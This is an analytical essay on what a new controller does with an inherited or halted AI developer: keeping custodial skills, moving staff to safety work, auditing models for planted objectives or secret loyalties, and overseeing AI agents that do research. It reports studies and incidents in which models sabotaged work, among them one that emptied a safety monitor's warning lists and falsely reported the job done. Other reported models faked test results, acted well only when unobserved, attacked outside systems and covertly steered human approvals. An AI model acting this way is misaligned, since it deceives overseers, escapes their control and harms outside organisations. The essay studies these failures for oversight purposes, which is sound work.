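A country that forgets how to build nuclear weapons finds it harder to look after the ones it still has. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge and the loss of materials and institutions among the things that make disarmament hard to reverse. Losing that knowledge suits a country that has dismantled all its warheads, but one that keeps some needs people who can tell whether an old warhead is still safe.

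The United States has been in this position since it stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson describes weapons scientists trying to train successors to maintain devices they cannot test. Gusterson (2005) writes that even changing the glue in an ageing weapon can alarm a design team, because nobody is sure the weapon will still work. The scientists rely on simulations and on test data from the 1950s and 1960s, which they have to interpret without help from the people who recorded it.

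A halted AI developer would similarly have to guard the stored weights, watch for misuse of any model still in service, and respond when a user found a new way past its safeguards. During the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, the people who had built the safeguards also fixed them. If the suspension had lasted ten years and those people had left, their successors would have had to repair a system they had not seen being built.

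A small custodial team could keep the skills needed to run, monitor and switch off a model, and let the skills for building a larger one lapse. These skills overlap, because correcting a model's behaviour often means training it a little more. The draft agreement makes this possible by allowing limited further training of existing models. But a team that can retrain a model safely also has some of the knowledge that the halt is supposed to remove, so inspectors would have to watch the custodians more closely than anyone else.

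### Paying scientists to stay put

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments faced the danger that weapons knowledge would spread, rather than be lost. Thousands of weapons scientists were suddenly poor, and Iran or North Korea might have hired them. The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 to keep them in peaceful work and in contact with foreign colleagues, and a sister centre opened in Kyiv. Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow centre as the model for supporting researchers under their agreement.

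Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the United States, the European Union, Japan and other funders chose among them. The centres paid the scientists directly so that their institutes could not keep the money. Tens of thousands of scientists took part, many only part-time, and the centres knew little about what they did the rest of the week.

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber (2005), provides the best evidence that Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work for rogue states. It reports a survey of 602 physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20 per cent said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Some who would consider such a job might never take one, and some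 respondents may have hidden their real answer. The grants may not be the cause, either, since scientists who win them may, for instance, have better prospects at home or in the West.

Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) examines emergency grants of $500 that the financier George Soros funded for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists shortly after the Soviet collapse. Applicants qualified if they had published enough in leading journals, so Ganguli could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, who were otherwise much alike. Among these scientists, a grant more than doubled publications and made recipients more likely to remain in science. However, Soros was trying to save basic research, so the study cannot show whether a grant would have kept a bomb designer away from a foreign weapons programme.

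Aid programs of this kind also struggled to reach the right people. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined 97 projects in a similar scheme run by the US Department of Energy. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists on them did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at some institutes said the money helped them recruit younger scientists, although the scheme was meant to occupy the old weapons workforce.

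The exodus may have been smaller than governments feared, with or without the grants. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where countries seeking a bomb found their workforce if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet scientists. Part of the answer is Abdul Qadeer Khan, who learned about uranium centrifuges while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s, took designs home to Pakistan, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. He was never an unemployed scientist, so a stipend would not have stopped him.

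A nuclear weapons programme needs more than expertise. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project. AI researchers who disperse after a shutdown likewise need chips and an employer who can afford them. If a halt controlled the chips, fewer of these researchers would be worth recruiting.

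Pay would be the biggest difference. For a Russian physicist in 1993, $500 was a large sum. Leading AI researchers have had offers worth tens of millions of dollars, and no public programme could match those for thousands of people. If only one company closed, stipends could do little because its rivals would outbid them. After a general halt there would be far fewer bidders, and a decent salary for interesting permitted work might be enough for most researchers.

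### Moving staff to safety work

A developer can also keep its researchers and change what they do. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken its own steps towards the laws he was proposing. It postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Ortutay, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety.

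Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also built restricted computing clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal the weights of its most sensitive models.

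Under redeployment, unlike a closure, rivals don't get the staff, the service continues, and the people who know how the models were trained are available to look for faults in them. Redeployment is also easy to reverse. This helps if the danger turns out to be small, but it is a drawback for a government that wants a lasting halt, because a team that has spent a few months on security can return to training models with its skills intact.

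Anthropic did this under its existing managers, who could explain the decision to people who trusted them. A new controller might meet more resistance. Researchers who joined to build the most capable models may see safety work as a demotion, particularly if a court or an unpopular owner has ordered it, and rivals would still offer them the kind of job they had before. Some skills also transfer better than others. An engineer who ran training clusters can probably help to secure them, but may have no talent for working out why a model deceives its users. The controller would also have to avoid moving too many people off the inference teams, which include the operators who keep the service running.

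Safety work can be hard to separate from ordinary development. Anthropic's plans include better training data and reinforcement learning environments, which are meant to improve the next model's alignment but could also make it more capable. Under the draft agreement, officials might have to classify some of that work as restricted research.

Anthropic is applying a similar restriction to its models. After it trains a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable. During that time, it can use the model for safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If AI systems come to do much of the research, a controller that reassigned only the human staff would not stop most of the capability work.

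The six-week delay was a real concession. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News, and leading American developers are often only a few months apart. But six weeks is a short time to learn a new specialism. It will become clear in January whether the engineers stay in their new posts once training of the next model begins and their old teams want them back.

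## Whether to keep, test or retire inherited AI systems

A new controller can ask the inherited engineers what happened under the old management and compare their accounts. It can ask an inherited model the same questions, but the answers are weak evidence because developers can train a model to deny what it does. The controller still has to decide quickly how far to trust the model, since customers depend on it. By 2026 the leading developers also depended on their own models for much of their research.

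### Why an owner might distrust its own model

Suppose a board dismisses a chief executive for concealing bad test results, and most of the people who trained the company's main model leave with her. One of them may have given the model a hidden objective. The training may also have gone wrong by accident, and if the team kept poor records, nobody can work out which data and rewards produced the fault. Examining the weights wouldn't settle whether either happened, because researchers can interpret only parts of them.

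An AI system's secret loyalty to a person would be worse than most accidents, because somebody would be ready to exploit it. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, described this danger in its 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop him. If AI systems did their work, far fewer people would have to agree. The head of a developer could have a model trained to serve him in secret, and governments might adopt it believing it obeyed the law. If that model then helped to train its successors, the loyalty could remain after he left the company.

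*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be an executive or a foreign state. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, some loyalties would produce one fixed action in response to a narrow trigger, while others would operate all the time, with the model using its own judgement about how to help.

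Only the narrow kind of secret loyalty has much evidence behind it. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger trained openly published Qwen models to favour somebody under specific conditions, and auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from ordinary ones. The same article also reports that in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

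Neither case shows that anyone can build a model that is secretly loyal to someone in everything it does. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that such a model could cause a catastrophe only if several conditions held at once, including that someone can train the loyalty into it. In most changes of control, accidental faults are more likely than secret loyalty. A new controller should worry more about loyalty when the person it has just removed had unusual personal power over training.

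### Searching for objectives that researchers planted

Researchers test their auditing methods by planting a problem in a model and asking colleagues who don't know what it is to find it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the software that rated its answers in training, including by exploiting that software's flaws. Three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would.

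Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early theory and stopped exploring others. Running many agents and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Success depended on tools for searching the training data and on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations. Anthropic had developed the agents on this puzzle, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

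In a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The team also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

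Using conversation alone, the agent made at least one correct guess out of ten in 35.5 per cent of attempts. A tool that used a second model to generate many varied prompts raised the figure to 58 per cent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest.

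Even with good evidence, the agent did not always find the right answer. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. An interpretability tool found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the faking. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a more capable investigator might do better. But the agent was allowed ten guesses, which is generous because a real controller would have to follow up every false one.

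These rates give a rough idea of how much a clean audit should reassure a controller. Suppose the controller starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would catch a real objective 58 per cent of the time, finding nothing reduces the suspicion to about 4.5 per cent. If it would catch one only 22 per cent of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 8 per cent. The controller won't know which detection rate applies, because that depends on how the old managers trained the model.

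*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a cruder problem. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the job was done. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results, and he correctly sorted all five models into saboteurs and harmless versions.

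The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but they did not show up in the averages or the overall summary. The researcher found them by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. Nobody had trained these models to hide their sabotage from an audit, so his success is weak evidence that the same method would catch a model built to deceive its owner.

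### Faults that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief extra training changes only a small part of a model, while a fault that develops during the main training could be spread throughout it.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could score well by cheating, and let a fault develop by itself. In later simulations, the model attacked computer systems, including those of outside companies, to get the answers it needed. It behaved well in tests where nothing appeared to be scoring it, and normal alignment evaluations gave little sign of the problem. No one had meant the model to become dangerous in this way, so asking the staff about their intentions would not have helped a new owner find the problem either.

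Anthropic has also had to investigate a fault in models it was using. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious.

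Anthropic needed a very large number of transcripts for the investigation. Its first search covered about 141,000 and missed a fourth incident from January. A wider search covered about 481 million. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that some of the models had dismissed good evidence to the contrary. It searched its training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of this habit but did not find a definitive cause.

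### Auditing without the original data or staff

Anthropic had its own logs, its training data and the people who built the models, and still couldn't trace the fault. A buyer who received only the weights would have to look for such a fault with much less information. The 2025 game also suggests that access matters, although four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

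Records of ordinary use matter as well as training data. The sabotaging models in the 2026 test misbehaved mostly in Anthropic's own work and otherwise acted much like the harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues had real examples of that work, so they knew what it looked like. An auditor without such records could spend weeks testing a model on the wrong tasks.

Comparison with a model known to be sound also helps. All five models in that test behaved more erratically than the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the harmless ones had behaved as well as Sonnet, the agent's scores would have exposed every saboteur. Auditors experienced with a family of models know what misbehaviour is normal for it, but newcomers have to learn this while the model is in service.

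A controller that has lost the training data can still test the model. The most successful tool in AuditBench worked by sending the model a great many varied prompts, and it needed neither the weights nor the training data. A controller that has lost the old team could start with this approach while it tries to recover what is missing.

It can also make recovery easier. After a bankruptcy, lawyers may want to delete sensitive archives, but an auditor should see them first. Former staff may be willing to talk if the company releases them from their confidentiality agreements for that purpose. Anthropic did something similar by allowing its employees to share confidential information with METR, which is investigating the four incidents for at least eight weeks.

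### Keep, retrain, go back or retire

After whatever audit it can manage, the controller has to do something with the model.

| Course | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and monitor | Staff who can investigate alarms and cut the model off | Harm can occur before anyone reacts |
| Retrain | Training staff, data and computing power | The fault may survive |
| Return to an older model | Stored weights and working software | The older model may have the same fault |
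| Retire | A substitute, and notice to users | Users lose a service they rely on |

Keeping the model makes sense when the suspicion is vague and the controller can limit what the model can do. The controller should remove the model's permissions, such as access to other computer systems, before removing the model itself.

Monitoring also has gaps, as Anthropic found when it checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a kind that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake.

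Retraining can reduce a known fault. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement. But 30 per cent is still high, and these were new models from a developer that had all its staff. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that deliberately planted behaviour could survive standard safety training. If an audit has not identified the fault, the people retraining the model cannot tell whether they have removed it.

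The new controller could also use retraining to plant a loyalty to itself in the model. A court or government that distrusted the previous owner may be no more trustworthy to the public than that owner was. Outside evaluators should therefore test the model again after retraining, and the controller should keep the earlier version so that the evaluators can compare the two.

A developer can quickly restore an older version of a model if it has kept the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter its users excessively, and restored the previous version within days. Qi and colleagues found that the version of their model from before the flawed training never made an unauthorised attack, so restoring it would have worked too. But both teams knew when the fault had appeared. Anthropic's fourth incident involved an early version of Claude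 Opus 4.6, so a controller that replaced Mythos 5 with an older model could not assume that the older model was free of the problem.

### Retirement without deletion

Many users protested in August 2025 when OpenAI suddenly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Some had built their working habits around the older model, while others were attached to its warm manner and wrote as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

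OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day, but that could be hundreds of thousands of people. A controller with an urgent safety reason can't always give two weeks' notice, but it can say what the danger is and which model will take over. A hospital may have to run new tests on a replacement that behaves differently before doctors can rely on it, so retiring a model can also create work for its users.

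OpenAI could reverse its decision because it still had the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models and the research value of old ones.

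The promise to keep retired models' weights is weakest when control of the company changes. A bankruptcy or closure could end both the company and its commitment, and a buyer might think it is free to change a published policy. But a new controller has its own reasons to keep the weights. It can bring a retired model back if the suspicion about it proves wrong. The weights are also evidence that auditors can re-examine if they develop better methods in two years.

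A stored model can also be stolen. Deletion is easier to justify for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, provided outside investigators have finished with it. It would be a bad choice in the first weeks after a takeover, when the people ordering the deletion might have something to hide.

### The Handoff report

Developers increasingly use AI agents to build their next models, so an inherited system may be doing the work of researchers and operators. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined this in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026). The paper uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to agents inside the company. The handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work.

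They divide the process into three components, which are moving at different speeds.

| Component | What agents take over | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Writing code, preparing data, scoring other models' answers | Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic adopts |
| Review | Checking other agents' work and watching for misconduct | People see less than 0.01 per cent of agents' activity |
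| Decisions | Setting research directions, approving training runs and releases | People still set the main directions and approve major steps |

Their main fear is that a company will hand research to a misaligned agent, one with aims its developer did not intend. Such an agent could distort the training or testing of its successor. The successor would then be more capable and also misaligned, and could do the same to the next model. Forethought's concern about inherited loyalties involves the same process, except that a person starts it deliberately.

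Competition pushes companies to hand more work to AI agents. Once agents do most of the work, people become the slowest part of it, so each further handoff saves more time than the last. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends around 80 per cent of the time in its working sessions waiting for human input. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect to complete this handoff in 2027 or 2028. Companies have often missed their own targets, and such forecasts also help attract investors.

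Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people examine about 50 of them. In one OpenAI incident in September 2026, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Even careful approval may provide little assurance. In 86 per cent of cases in a trial that the report cites, people chose the option their AI agent had covertly been told to favour.

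Apollo wants the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a reporting standard. Developers would plant deliberate flaws in agents' work and report how many got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security already tests its staff this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. Companies would also report how long people take to review and fix a problem, how much computing power agents can use without approval, and which decisions only a person may make. Apollo could gain business from the standard because it already runs such tests on both companies' monitors, but the measures are sensible whoever carries them out.

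### What 26 per cent means

Anthropic has published an estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At that level, the agent completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the results. Anthropic said that Claude was not working fully autonomously in any part of the research the company had measured.

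The 26 per cent figure doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment, although Pistillo and colleagues interpret it that way in their summary. An agent can lead a coding task without having any say in whether the company releases a model, and later in the report they accept that the important decisions remain with people. But the share grew from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, so it could be much higher by the time a disputed takeover reaches court.

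The 26 per cent figure is also Anthropic's estimate of itself, and it used its own models to rate the work. METR carried out an independent assessment in November, but according to Apollo's report, most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version. A buyer should ask for the underlying records, broken down by team, before the sale, because an average of 26 per cent could mean that every team uses agents for a quarter of its work, or that a few lines of research already run almost without people.

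### When agents are part of the staff

A controller that keeps a developer's models also keeps part of its workforce. AI agents cannot resign or move to a rival, which weakens the bargaining position of the people who can. They also leave a record of nearly everything they do, which is more than most engineers leave, so less of their know-how is tacit. No one could read the whole record, but a successor can search it for the reason behind an odd-looking setting.

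However, a controller that depends on agents loses more by withdrawing a suspect model, because this stops much of its own research as well as a service for customers. The suspect model may even be doing the audit. In its wider search, Anthropic picked out 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and then used Claude to review them. A new controller could use another developer's model for this work, or an older one from before the suspected period, and have people check a sample of the results.

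The people who remain may know less than their job titles suggest. Apollo's report quotes Anthropic's admission that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". An engineer who has spent a year approving agents' work could have a spotless record and still be unable to repair the system without their help. Before offering retention agreements, the controller should ask teams to trace a fault or restore a service with the agents switched off. The exercise would identify the people the controller most needs to keep, who might not be the best paid or the most senior.

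Reviewers and monitoring staff become more valuable as automation advances, because so few of them oversee so many agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. A buyer looking for savings might see that agents do most of the research and cut the remaining people, even though they are the only ones checking it.

Somebody also has to take over authority over the agents. Companies have not said clearly which decisions they will always reserve for people. On the first day, a new controller could name the people who must approve large training runs, releases, the retirement of a model and any weakening of the monitoring. It should also find out which passwords, computing budgets and training systems the agents can use, and withdraw any access they don't need, as it would for employees whose loyalty was in doubt.

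These checks would slow the research, but the controller can choose how many agents it runs. Apollo's report describes a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 alarms. At 50 a week, people would need almost two years to review them all, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency. A controller that has lost half its reviewers in the takeover should run fewer agents until it has replaced them.
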